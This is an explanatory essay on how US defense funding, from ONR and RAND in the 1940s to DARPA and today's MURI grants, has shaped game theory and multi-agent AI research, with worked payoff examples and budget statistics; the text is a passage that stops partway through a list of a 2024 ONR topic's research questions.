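# How military research funding shapes foundational work on multi-agent AI

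## Multi-agent AI and how defense money reaches it

Multi-agent AI is the study and design of systems in which several artificial decision-makers, or agents, act in a shared environment. An agent may be a robot, a trading program, or a language model working on a task alongside copies of itself. Researchers study what each agent should do when the result depends on what the others do, how agents can learn to do it, and how the whole group will behave. Much of the mathematics comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on several parties' choices. In the United States, the Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, provides a good part of the money for this work at universities. The department has its own interest in the research because drone swarms, missile defense and the defense of computer networks all involve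 many decision-makers at once.

### Three kinds of game

Two robots must each choose between two sites, North and South. They choose at the same moment and cannot talk. Each cell in the tables below gives Robot 1's payoff, then Robot 2's. A payoff is a number for how good that robot's owner considers the outcome.

Suppose Robot 1 is a guard and Robot 2 is an intruder. The guard wins if they meet, and otherwise the intruder wins.

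| Guard and intruder | Robot 2: North | Robot 2: South |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: North** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Robot 1: South** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

This is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one per agent, such that no agent can do better by changing its own choice alone. No cell of this table qualifies, because in every cell the loser would have done better at the other site. The game has an equilibrium only if the robots choose at random. If the guard goes North with probability *p*, the intruder's expected payoff is (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* from going North and 2*p* − 1 from going South. The two are equal only when *p* is one half, and at any other value the intruder can exploit the guard by choosing the site with the higher payoff. The same reasoning holds for the intruder,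 so each robot should toss a fair coin. A guard that does so averages zero whatever the intruder does, so its designer does not need to predict the intruder.

Both robots now belong to one rescue service. Each site has rubble that takes two robots to lift, and more people are trapped at North.

| Rescue team | Robot 2: North | Robot 2: South |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: North** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot 1: South** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

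In a team game all agents receive the same payoff, so the only problem is coordination, which can still be hard. Suppose two robots each receive 1 if they meet at South, more if they meet at North, and 0 if they end up apart. Meeting at either place is a Nash equilibrium, because a robot that left alone would reduce its payoff to 0. Robots that have learned to meet at South can therefore stay there indefinitely, although both would be better off at North.

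In the final case, the robots belong to different companies. Work on the rubble still requires both robots, but Robot 1's owner earns more at North and Robot 2's owner earns more at South.

| Two owners | Robot 2: North | Robot 2: South |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: North** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot 1: South** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

This is a mixed-motive game, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both owners want the robots to meet, but they disagree about where. The two meeting points are again equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each robot goes to its owner's favorite site three-quarters of the time. The robots then miss each other five times in eight, and each owner averages 0.75, less than the 1 it would get by accepting the other's site. To do better, the owners need something outside the table, such as a binding promise, a rule for taking turns, or a third party both trust.

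The three tables have the same robots and sites but differ in who owns the robots and what the owners want, which in practice a researcher often has to decide when setting up the model. Framing is the choice to model a multi-agent problem as zero-sum, team or mixed-motive, and it determines which questions can be studied. Modeling two companies' robots as a team removes the bargaining, while modeling them as enemies removes any gain from an agreement. The source of the money could affect this choice. An armed force has opponents and owns its own fleet, so it can easily see the uses of the guard-and-intruder table and the rescue table. It also has allies, contractors and rivals it would prefer not to fight, so a military funder has reasons to pay for the two-owner case as well, though whether it does is an empirical question.

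### From the defense budget to a university group

Congress appropriates funds each year for the DoD's research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this funding came to $143.7 billion in fiscal 2025, and the DoD accounted for half of all federal research and development in fiscal 2024. (Fiscal 2025 ended in September 2025.) Most of the money has little to do with research as universities use the word. The largest category, at 37 percent, pays for upgrades to systems already in the field or close to it. The three categories that make up "science and technology", coded 6.1 to 6.3, received $18.9 billion, or 13 percent.

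Foundational work on multi-agent AI falls mostly under the first two codes. The DoD's financial regulation, which MITRE's *Budget Activity Codes* reproduces, defines basic research (6.1) as study aimed at greater knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", but also ties it to fields "related to long-term national security needs". Applied research (6.2) is study "to understand the means to meet a recognized and specific need". A proof that a certain learning rule always reaches an equilibrium would ordinarily be 6.1, while adapting the rule to drones that lose radio contact would be 6.2.

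The table gives recent amounts from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the official list of research budget lines. The 2026 column includes money from the 2025 reconciliation law, a one-time spending act outside the regular appropriations.

| $ million | 2025 actual | 2026 total | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1), all DoD | 2,683 | 2,401 | 2,145 |
| of which Army | 491 | 554 | 396 |
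| of which Navy | 600 | 605 | 525 |
| of which DARPA | 366 | 358 | 388 |
| Applied research (6.2), all DoD | 6,232 | 7,941 | 6,088 |
| DARPA, all categories | 4,409 | 4,789 | 5,039 |

Basic research is thus a small and shrinking part of a growing budget. The department's 2027 request for basic research is a fifth below its 2025 spending. Its overall 2027 request includes $54.6 billion for a single prototype line, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 25 times the amount for all basic research. Nearly all of that $54.6 billion is mandatory funding, which comes outside the regular yearly appropriation.

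Congress divides the funds by organization, which determines the officials a researcher deals with. The Army, Navy and Air Force accounts support the Army Research Office (ARO), the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR). These service research offices fund most DoD university grants in basic research. Their program officers, each with a scientific specialty and a budget, write topics, choose among proposals with the help of reviewers, and oversee the grants. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has a separate "defense-wide" account and instead runs fixed-term programs with set goals, phases and tests.

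The Office of Naval Research (ONR) can spend money from the Navy's budget line for University Research Initiatives through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a yearly competition for team grants. According to ONR's *Multidisciplinary University Research Initiatives (MURI) Program*, the participating defense agencies choose the topics, which change each year, and only US universities may apply. Awards usually run for three years with an option for two more, at roughly half a million to a million dollars a year. The winning team's universities take their overhead, and the rest can pay doctoral students to work on problems like the two-owner table.

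This funding has an uncertain future. The Navy's University Research Initiatives line fell from $113 million in 2025 to $69 million in 2026, and the 2027 request includes nothing for it. The Navy may be moving the work to another line, but its general basic research line, the natural place for it, would also decline slightly. The Army's corresponding line would fall from $105 million to $63 million, and its separate line for basic research in AI and machine learning, $17 million in 2026, also has no request. DARPA's basic research would grow by 8 percent. If Congress agreed to all this, total funding would shrink, and a larger share of it would come through programs with targets and tests rather than grants from the service offices.

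The legal form of the award also determines how much say the agency keeps after it has paid. A grant supports a project that the researcher proposed, and the agency takes little part in the work, so most of the program officer's influence comes before the award and again at renewal. A cooperative agreement is similar, except that agency staff are substantially involved. *Federal Obligations for R&D Contracts Increase 1.8% in FY 2022* (2024), from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal office that counts research spending, explains that under a contract the agency specifies the deliverables and gains rights to the results. Congress also allows the DoD to use "other transaction" agreements, which are neither grants nor ordinary contracts, for research and prototypes. These agreements fall outside most procurement rules, so the two sides can negotiate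 terms such as ownership of inventions case by case. They appeal to companies that avoid normal government contracting, and a university may take part as a company's partner. A single DARPA program can use several of these forms, so one group may have much more freedom to change course than another working on the same problem.

### The defense share of university computer science

Estimates of how much of the field this money supports depend on who counts. Official statistics for fiscal 2024 include three different figures for computer and information sciences.

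| What the figure counts | Federal total | DoD | DoD share | NSF share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending that universities report | $2,597m | $1,151m | 44% | 35% |
| Research funds that agencies report committing to universities | $1,437m | $294m | 20% | 60% |
| The same, basic research only | $894m | $99m | 11% | 81% |

NSF is the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of computer science. The top row comes from NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, the middle row from its *Federal obligations for research performed at higher education institutions*, and the bottom row from its *Federal obligations for basic research performed at higher education institutions*. The DoD is the largest federal funder of academic computer science in the top row but a distant second in the bottom row.

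Several things explain the gap. The universities' figure includes development work as well as research, and according to NCSES, the underlying survey also covers money that reaches a campus through another institution. Universities and funding agencies also label fields differently. The Air Force files $535 million of its $613 million in university research under engineering and less than $2 million under computer science, regardless of the researchers' departments. The basic research figure of 11 percent is probably also too low because the table excludes the Army, which has a basic research budget of around half a billion dollars and runs ARO. The 44 percent, meanwhile, includes some large and unusual institutions. Johns Hopkins University, whose Applied Physics Laboratory is a major defense research center, accounts for $228 million of the $1,151 million in the ranking of universities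 in NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. Without that sum, the share would be 39 percent.

The lower rows are the better guide to theory, and the top row to the wider environment in which theorists train and find jobs. Neither isolates multi-agent AI, which is spread over several departments and which no official statistic tracks. Universities report that the DoD provides 60 percent of federal money in electrical engineering, where much research on controlling groups of robots takes place, and 28 percent in mathematics and statistics. It provides less than 3 percent in economics, where game theory is also studied. Someone who studies bargaining between self-interested parties can therefore work in a discipline with almost no defense money, which would be difficult for someone who studies drone formations.

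The DoD's share of federal funding for university R&D in all fields rose from 13 percent in 2014 to 16 percent in 2024. Its funding grew from $4.9 billion to $10.2 billion over that period, not adjusted for inflation, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures, by federal agency*. The 2027 budget request would cut NSF by 54.7 percent and defense basic research by 9 percent, as Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) reports, so the DoD's share could rise again even as its spending falls. If those two cuts were applied to the 2024 figures for basic computer science and other agencies' funding stayed the same, the DoD's share would rise from 11 to about 18 percent. Congress can refuse the request, but the calculation shows that a funder's influence depends on other funders' spending as much as on its own.

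### What it means to "shape" research

Even if the military provides a large share of the funding, it may affect the research a great deal or hardly at all. "Shape" can mean four things, and a researcher who studies the robots above can serve as an example of each.

A funder can select people whose work it already likes. Suppose a researcher works on guard-and-intruder games and would have continued with other money or none. If ONR reads the papers, likes them and funds the researcher, the research is the same as it would have been. A funder can also steer research, as when someone working on the two-owner game sees a solicitation (a published call for proposals) about adversaries and switches to that subject, which they would not have done without the funder.

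The money can also enlarge a line of work. A researcher who would have had one student on guard-and-intruder games now has five, and ten years later those students have students of their own. The literature on zero-sum games is then larger, relative to neighboring topics, than it would have been, even though no established researcher changed subject. Finally, funding can change how researchers describe their results. The introduction might mention contested environments instead of traffic, while the theorem stays the same. This looks like the most harmless of the four effects, but it may still influence which readers find the paper and what they try to build from it.

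In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue that DoD calls for basic research steer researchers. They assembled 7,187 solicitation documents from 2007 to 2023 and read a selection closely. In the call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, the DoD invites "blue sky" research, but its listed aims include new capabilities for the department and students trained for the defense workforce. In a call for work on laser-based remote sensing, the ARO notes that the results could support artillery targeting. Widder and colleagues infer that applicants improve their chances by presenting their work in terms of defense needs, and so learn to think about problems as the department does. They also point out that some institutions depend heavily on DoD money. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, gets 42 percent of its research funding from the department.

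The documents are good evidence of what the agencies wanted but weaker evidence of what researchers then did. An applicant could add a sentence about artillery to an unchanged plan for studying lasers, and the solicitation would read the same as if the plan had changed. Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment" because military priorities also form around what laboratories have to offer. If a program officer writes a topic after reading the leading groups' recent papers, a match between the topic and later research may mean that the researchers influenced the agency.

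The easiest evidence to collect is the acknowledgments in which researchers thank their funders. Thousands of these are available, and they help establish who paid. They cannot separate the four kinds of influence, because the same words ("supported by ONR") would appear in every case above. Calling a grant's influence steering is a claim about what the researcher would have done without the grant, and an acknowledgment records only what happened with it. Many papers list three or four funders without indicating which paid for which idea, and some describe work that was largely finished before the award began. Acknowledgments also miss some effects of defense funding. A student whom a defense grant drew into the field may later publish on NSF money, and the two-owner paper has no acknowledgments because the researcher dropped it to answer the solicitation.

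## Early military patrons of game theory and distributed AI, 1946 to 2000

The law that created the Office of Naval Research (ONR) in August 1946 charged it to "plan, foster and encourage scientific research" for the sake of naval power and national security, according to the agency's *ONR Historical Timeline 1950-1940*. The National Science Foundation did not open until 1950, so in the late 1940s a mathematician who wanted federal money for students usually applied to the armed forces. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published game theory's founding book in 1944. The theory's strongest result, which von Neumann had proved in 1928, concerned two-player zero-sum games, so the first military patrons took on a theory that already handled conflict better than cooperation.

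### Supply problems at Princeton

Supply problems led the Navy to pay for game theory at Princeton. George Dantzig, who worked on planning for the Air Force, had developed linear programming, a method for maximizing or minimizing a linear function under linear constraints. A typical use is finding the cheapest way to ship goods from several depots to several markets. In the fall of 1947 Dantzig consulted von Neumann, who saw that the method was closely connected to zero-sum games.

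The guard-and-intruder game can be solved as a linear program. The guard goes North with probability *p*, and its designer wants the largest average, *v*, that the guard can be sure of. The designer therefore maximizes *v* subject to 2*p* − 1 ≥ *v* (for an intruder at North), 1 − 2*p* ≥ *v* (for an intruder at South) and 0 ≤ *p* ≤ 1. The objective and constraints are all linear, and the solution is the fair coin again, with *v* = 0. The intruder's designer solves a mirror-image program to hold the guard's average as low as possible, and the result is also 0.

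Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, and two graduate students, Harold Kuhn and David Gale, gave the first rigorous proof that paired programs of this kind have equal values whenever either has a finite solution. According to Kjeldsen's *Tucker, Albert William*, ONR set up a logistics branch within its mathematics program, funded Tucker's project as a trial in the summer of 1948 and supported it until 1972. The group went on to study nonlinear problems and the pure mathematics of convex functions. Kjeldsen describes ONR as a link between military interests and peacetime university research, through which practical questions could lead to highly theoretical results.

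Tucker had written his doctoral thesis in topology, and joined the project after meeting Dantzig when Dantzig visited Princeton. Military funding seems to have steered his research, since he was an established mathematician who took up a subject the military had brought to the university, although the conversation with Dantzig may have mattered as much as the grant. It is less clear whether military funding steered John Nash. Tucker supervised Nash's thesis on what are now called Nash equilibria, and the ONR project made Princeton a center for such work. But in the 1950 note that introduced the idea, Nash thanked the Atomic Energy Commission for financial support and did not mention the Navy.

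### The prisoner's dilemma at RAND

The Air Force's main source of game theory was the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California. RAND began in 1946 as a military research project and became an independent nonprofit in 1948 with the help of a $1 million loan from the Ford Foundation (Philanthropy Roundtable). Its mathematicians defined game theory broadly. *Game Theory* (Kahn and Mann, 1957), a draft chapter for a book on military planning, called it the study of any conflict situation, including those in which the parties' aims only partly differ.

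The best-known game of this type came from an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at RAND in January 1950. Two people played 100 rounds of the game below for pennies and could communicate only through their choices. Each cell gives Row's payoff in cents, then Column's. The labels "cooperate" and "defect" came later.

| Flood and Dresher's game | Column: defect | Column: cooperate |
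|---|---|---|
| **Row: cooperate** | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
| **Row: defect** | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

Row and Column each earn more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, though both would earn more if both cooperated. Repeating the game 100 times does not change the prediction. Both players should defect in the last round because there are no later rounds for their choices to affect. Since that outcome is already settled, cooperating in round 99 cannot change it, so both should defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

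Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reports that Row earned 40 cents and Column 65. Constant defection would have given them 0 and 50 cents, and constant cooperation 50 cents and a dollar. Row cooperated 68 times and Column 78 times, according to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. Together with the earnings, these counts imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14, while Row alone defected in 18 and Column alone in 8. Row resented Column's higher payoff ("He can't stand success," Column wrote) and kept defecting, which Column punished on the next move. Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98, then Row defected in round 99 and both defected in round 100.

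Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against Nash's theory and for a rule of splitting the difference. Nash replied that the players were in one long game, in which a strategy includes reactions to the other side's earlier moves. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Over exactly 100 rounds this is nearly an equilibrium, and it becomes a true one if the end is uncertain enough. Let δ be the chance that another round follows. Row expects to earn ½ ÷ (1 − δ) cents by cooperating, or 1 cent once and nothing afterwards by defecting, so Row should cooperate if δ is at least ½. Column earns 1 cent a round by cooperating, or 2 cents once and ½ cent a round afterwards by defecting, so Column should cooperate if δ is at least ⅔. The experiment had only one pair of players, too few to settle the argument. A decade later Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description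 of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, was still trying to explain why experimenters found such different rates of cooperation, and attributed the differences mostly to their methods.

Tucker saw the game on Dresher's blackboard and made up the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better to confess although both would be better off silent. Researchers have since used the game to model arms races and paying for public goods. Its use for arms races is of obvious interest to an air force, but that came after the experiment, which Flood and Dresher had designed to test a theory. Flood's other work had even less to do with weapons. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) discusses the sale of a used car and the fair division of five parcels among five people. Another of Flood's RAND papers, *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments*, adapts a model of how rats learn to players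 who improve during a series of games.

### Isaacs's pursuit games

Rufus Isaacs worked on a problem that RAND's mathematicians were discussing, which was how a missile should chase an aircraft. A missile on a collision course would miss if the pilot turned, and every other rule they proposed had a similar weakness. The solution, according to Isaacs's later account quoted in MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, was to recognize that nobody could find the best pursuit without also asking what the best evasion was.

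In one of the examples from *Games of Pursuit*, a 1951 RAND report, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot. The car is faster but cannot turn sharply, and the pedestrian hopes to delay until help arrives. Let *V*(*x*) be the time to capture from position *x* if both play as well as possible. The driver picks a steering angle *u* to shorten this time, the pedestrian picks a direction *w* to lengthen it, and the position changes at the rate *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*). As one second passes, the time remaining under best play should fall by one second. In modern notation:

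min over *u*, max over *w* of [1 + ∇*V*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*)] = 0

Here ∇*V* · *f* is the rate at which the remaining time changes. Solving the equation for *V* gives both sides' best moves from every position. Isaacs called such problems differential games because the positions follow differential equations.

RAND did little with Isaacs's theory of differential games. Colleagues were enthusiastic at first but later called the work too hard or not rigorous, and a journal rejected it. Isaacs wanted RAND to back a joint effort or, failing that, a long investigation by Isaacs alone. RAND backed neither, and Isaacs left in 1954. According to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, the theory circulated only in internal RAND papers until 1965. A teaching fellowship abroad, which began in 1963, gave Isaacs time to write the book that made it known. Military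 relevance did not guarantee lasting support, since the Air Force's institute supplied the question and paid Isaacs for six years but then dropped the theory that most directly served its sponsor.

### Disarmament and hidden information

The next patron, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was a civilian body. It hired Mathematica, a research company in Princeton, to study the mathematics of arms control. Morgenstern and Kuhn recruited a group that included John Harsanyi, Reinhard Selten and Gérard Debreu, who all later won the Nobel prize in economics. Between 1965 and 1968, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied gradual disarmament, in which each side is uncertain about the other's weapons and so does not know what a given agreement is worth to it.

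They modeled this as a repeated game with incomplete information. One of several games is picked at random, at least one player does not know which, and the players then repeat that game many times. Every move by an informed player may reveal something about which game was picked. In the example below, Game A and Game B are equally likely, and only Player 1 learns which was picked. Each number is the amount Player 1 gains and Player 2 loses.

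| | Game A: Left | Game A: Right | Game B: Left | Game B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 1: Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a single round, Player 1 should choose Top in Game A and Bottom in Game B. Over many rounds this is a mistake, because Player 2 sees the first move, learns which game it is and holds Player 1 to zero from then on. If Player 1 ignores the information and tosses a coin each time, Player 1 gains an average of ¼ per round whatever Player 2 does. In other games Player 1 should reveal everything, and in some Player 1 should reveal only part of the information, by choosing moves at random with odds that depend on the true game.

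Aumann and Maschler found a formula for all of these cases. Let *p* be Player 2's initial probability for Game A, and let *u*(*p*) be what Player 1 can secure per round without using the information. If a string is stretched tight over the graph of *u*, its height at *p* is the most that Player 1 can secure per round in the long run. Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, a review of the book that collects the reports, adds that over *n* rounds Player 1 can beat this by at most a constant divided by √*n*. In the example, *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*). This graph is an arch, so the string lies along it everywhere and Player 1 gains nothing by revealing information.

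The example is zero-sum, and so are four of the book's five chapters, although the agency had asked about negotiation. The fifth chapter covers cases where both sides would gain from cooperating but cannot, because they lack trust and could cheat. It also describes ways to reach agreement, such as a lottery that the two sides run together. Each secretly picks heads or tails, and the result depends on whether the picks match, so neither can bias it alone. These results depend heavily on the zero-sum chapters, and Sergiu Hart completed the analysis of the cooperative case nearly 20 years later. The zero-sum emphasis came from the state of the mathematics, not from a request for research on combat, so the type of game in a paper can be a misleading guide to what its funder wanted.

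The contract also produced research that applied well beyond its subject. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, by Aumann, Maschler and Stearns, covers concealment, signaling and learning in any repeated competition. Game theorists cited the reports for decades, although they were unpublished until 1995 and Sorin had to get three of them from a colleague. In AI, *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) starts from Aumann and Maschler's theory.

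### The Mansfield Amendment

DARPA, called ARPA until 1972, became the main military patron of computer science in the 1960s. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how the agency's computing office often interpreted "useful to the military services" very broadly in that decade. In 1969, as the Vietnam War divided universities, Senator Mike Mansfield secured a clause in the fiscal 1970 military authorization law that barred the DoD from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

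The amendment's strict wording lasted only a year, after which Congress required just a potential relationship to a military function, in the opinion of the secretary of defense. Its effect on ARPA lasted longer. The agency handed its university materials laboratories to NSF, added "Defense" to its name in 1972, and increasingly expected computing projects to name an application. Tighter budgets and new directors also contributed to these changes, so it is hard to say how much the amendment caused. It certainly changed the paperwork, because after 1969 officials had a legal reason to attach a military purpose to any project, including one that would have gone ahead anyway. Statements of military relevance from the 1970s are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that the military steered research.

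### Sensor networks and the Contract Net

Distributed AI, the early name for much of what is now multi-agent AI, took one of its standard problems from DARPA's Distributed Sensor Networks program, which developed ways to track targets with many scattered sensors and computers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Distributed Sensor Networks* (1983) describes a test bed for detecting low-flying aircraft by sound. Each node had nine microphones and could determine the direction of a sound, but locating the aircraft took at least two nodes. In tests with recordings of a helicopter, three microphones did about as well as nine if their spacing suited the frequencies of the sound, but the wrong spacing produced detections of aircraft that weren't there.

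A network like this needs some way to decide which node does what. The Contract Net, which Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, demonstrated on a simulated sensor network, lets the nodes settle it among themselves:

1. **Announcement.** Node 25 can process signals but has no sensors. It broadcasts a message describing the task and its own position, who may bid (nodes in Area A with a sensor), what a bid must contain (the bidder's position and a list of its sensors) and a deadline.
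2. **Bid.** Node 42 is eligible. It ranks the announcements it has received by distance, waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline in case a closer one turns up, and sends node 25 its position and a list of three sensors.
3. **Award.** Node 25 compares the bids, looking for good coverage of the area and a mix of sensor types. It awards node 42 a contract that names two of the three sensors.

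Node 25 is now the manager and node 42 the contractor, but only for this task. A contractor can split up its work and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too. The system needs no central controller, and a new node can join by answering announcements.

The bids contain no prices, unlike those in most auctions. (DARPA takes up auctions again in a 2026 program.) They also contain no safeguard against a node that exaggerates its abilities. Davis and Smith (1981) explain why in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*. They define cooperation as "benevolent problem solving behavior" among systems that are perfectly willing to help one another, and set aside the problem of enforcing compromise between parties that are not. In the terms used here, they chose a team game. They therefore use "negotiation" in a very different sense from the disarmament agency.

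Assuming that agents cooperate suits a sensor network with one owner, and a military funder would have had no reason to object. But Davis and Smith say they made this assumption because they were designing a whole system for a single task and could make its parts as cooperative as they liked. The idea also did not depend on a military problem. The 1981 paper compares its surveillance example to ship and air traffic control, and Smith (1980), in *Applications of the Contract Net Framework*, applies the contract net protocol to the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another.

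The sponsors were just as mixed. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith thanks ARPA, NSF, the National Institutes of Health (for a computing facility at Stanford) and Defence Research Establishment Atlantic, the Canadian military laboratory where Smith worked. Davis and Smith thank ARPA for money that came through an ONR contract, so an ONR contract number does not always mean the Navy chose the work.

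The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, developed at the University of Massachusetts, simulated a network of nodes that tracked passing vehicles. Each node received incomplete and noisy data, estimated the vehicles' routes and exchanged partial results with other nodes. Researchers could change which area a node covered or what it passed on, and see how well the network did. *Distributing a Distributed Problem Solving Network Simulator*, which describes a version that ran across several computers, carries a contract number in the style of the Office of Naval Research (ONR). The testbed's designers also had civilian money. Corkill and Lesser (1984) list a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant in *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network*. Vehicle tracking was a defense problem that became a common test for the field, but the researchers mostly wanted to learn how nodes with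 partial information can avoid repeating or obstructing one another's work.

### KQML, a language for agents

By 1990 the problem was that programs from different laboratories could not exchange knowledge. DARPA, AFOSR, NSF and a nonprofit, the Corporation for National Research Initiatives, sponsored the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). Each KQML message is labeled with the kind of act it performs, such as asking, telling or subscribing to updates. Other fields give the sender, the receiver, the content, and the content's language and vocabulary. A program can therefore route a message, or identify it as a question, without interpreting the content.

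Tim Finin and colleagues, who helped design KQML, explained it in 1994 with a query about the price of IBM shares. The civilian example shows how little any particular use shaped the design. DARPA may also have had a use for KQML, since defense planners had many incompatible programs to connect. Like the Contract Net, KQML gave agents a common form for their messages but did not address whether they had reason to be honest.

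### How historians read the record

Historians disagree about how these patrons affected the field, as they do about military funding of physics. Philip Mirowski gives them the largest role. In *Machine Dreams* (2002), he argues that the military kept game theory alive while most economists ignored it, and that wartime and Cold War concerns entered economics along with the mathematics. The Princeton and RAND programs support the first claim, but the second is harder to reconcile with Flood's used-car example or RAND's loss of interest in Isaacs's work.

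In *The Closed World* (1996), Paul Edwards argues that engineers and military officers influenced each other in the development of computing. Engineers taught officers what computers might do and learned from them which problems mattered. The sensor networks fit this account well. In *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015), Paul Erickson emphasizes that many groups took up game theory, from military planners to psychologists and biologists, each using the pieces it needed. His account best explains why the prisoner's dilemma spread so far from RAND, though it explains less about why the game was invented there.

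Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist and game theorist at the University of Michigan, attacked the military use of game theory. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), he argued that nuclear strategists used the theory's authority to support calculations based on guessed payoffs, and that their way of thinking left no room for moral questions. He still valued the mathematics, especially the prisoner's dilemma, because it showed how two players could each calculate correctly and both be worse off for it. He and Albert Chammah spent years running experiments with it. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs to play the repeated game against one another. Rapoport's entry, which cooperated first and then copied the other program's last move, won.

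## How a MURI topic is written and awarded

To win a grant from the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), researchers must propose work on a topic that a defense agency has already written. Program officers at the three service research offices (ONR, ARO and AFOSR) propose topics within their agencies, and the agencies publish the ones they choose in a joint yearly announcement. For fiscal 2026, the Department of Defense (2025) published 22 topics, on subjects as different as fungal networks, hypersonic flight and the evaluation of generative AI. Each topic has one or more "research topic chiefs", who answer applicants' questions and later judge their proposals. Some topics involve many more officials, such as one on augmented reality that lists eleven other participants from the department's research offices and laboratories.

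### From white paper to award

Applicants usually begin with a white paper, a short outline of their idea. This step is optional, but the department strongly recommends it and also urges applicants to talk to the topic chief before writing a full proposal. White papers for fiscal 2026 were due on May 2, 2025. The topic chief could judge them alone or chair a panel of government experts, and the department planned to reply by June 13. Teams then had twelve weeks to write full proposals.

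The topic chief and other government scientists judge these proposals on scientific merit, the likely advance in understanding, relevance to the department's mission, the team's qualifications and facilities, its links with defense laboratories and industry, and cost. Outside advisers may comment, but only government staff may choose the winners. (At the National Science Foundation, outside researchers usually review proposals, though program officers also recommend which ones to fund.) The department then checks the leading researchers for ties to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and can refuse an award if the university cannot reduce the risk.

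The department had hoped to notify winners in January 2026 and start the grants in May, but it announced the results on October 29, almost 18 months after the white papers were due. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026), the 20 winning teams came from 57 institutions. Their awards average $7.5 million over five years, or $1.5 million a year, which is the top of the typical range given in the call for proposals.

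| Stage | Who sets the terms | Number in fiscal 2026 | Share that advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The agencies write the question | 22 topics | – |
| White paper | Applicants propose an approach, and the topic chief or a panel judges it | 451 | 16.4% |
| Full proposal | Applicants write a detailed plan, and government staff choose | 74 | 27.0% |
| Award | The department and the team agree on the final scope and budget | 20 | – |

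Overall, 20 of the 451 white papers, or 4.4 percent, led to an award. (These rates assume that every full proposal began as a white paper.) The largest cut came at the white paper stage, when 377 dropped out. One official can also have the most power at this stage, since a topic chief may review the white papers alone. The average topic attracted about 20 white papers and three or four full proposals. There were 20 awards for 22 topics, so at least two topics received none.

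The funder alone sets the question when it writes the topic. Applicants then choose the methods, the theorems to attempt and the people, and the funder decides which proposals to fund. It can also fund only part of a proposal, in which case the two sides agree on changes. The department credits MURI's success to "close management" by program officers and their "active role in providing research guidance". This suggests that program officers are more involved after the award than a grant legally requires, although a professor with five years of funding has some freedom to ignore their advice.

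The budget affects how many approaches to a question the department can support. For fiscal 2024, it expected to spend about $276 million on 25 topics, enough for at least 35 awards of $7.5 million. For fiscal 2026, it expected to spend $170 million on 22 topics, barely enough for one such award each. A topic chief who wanted to fund two rival approaches in 2026 would in effect have needed another topic to receive no award.

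### The 2024 topic on multi-agent systems

The Department of Defense (2023) included an ONR topic called "Theory and Algorithms for Learning and Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems" in its announcement for fiscal 2024. The topic's chiefs were three ONR program officers, Behzad Kamgar-Parsi, David Phillips and Marc Steinberg. They offered up to $1.5 million a year for five years to a team of at most eight faculty members.

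The description begins with the success of deep learning at the game of Go, which it contrasts with real situations. In these, agents have imperfect information, their surroundings change, they may not know one another's payoffs, and many of them partly cooperate and partly compete. The objective was to study "cooperative-competitive" systems in which "games may not be zero-sum". This is a mixed-motive framing, and it covers the case of the two robots with different owners. ONR suggested four questions:

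1. For which kinds of problem can researchers prove that a solution exists, and by what standard? The possible standards included Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium and low regret.
2. When an equilibrium takes too much computation to reach, is there another kind of solution that takes less?
3. Can learning algorithms be general and cheap to run, and still provably reach the best solution or come close to it?
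4. When agents' goals are not fully known, can an algorithm learn them by watching what the agents do?

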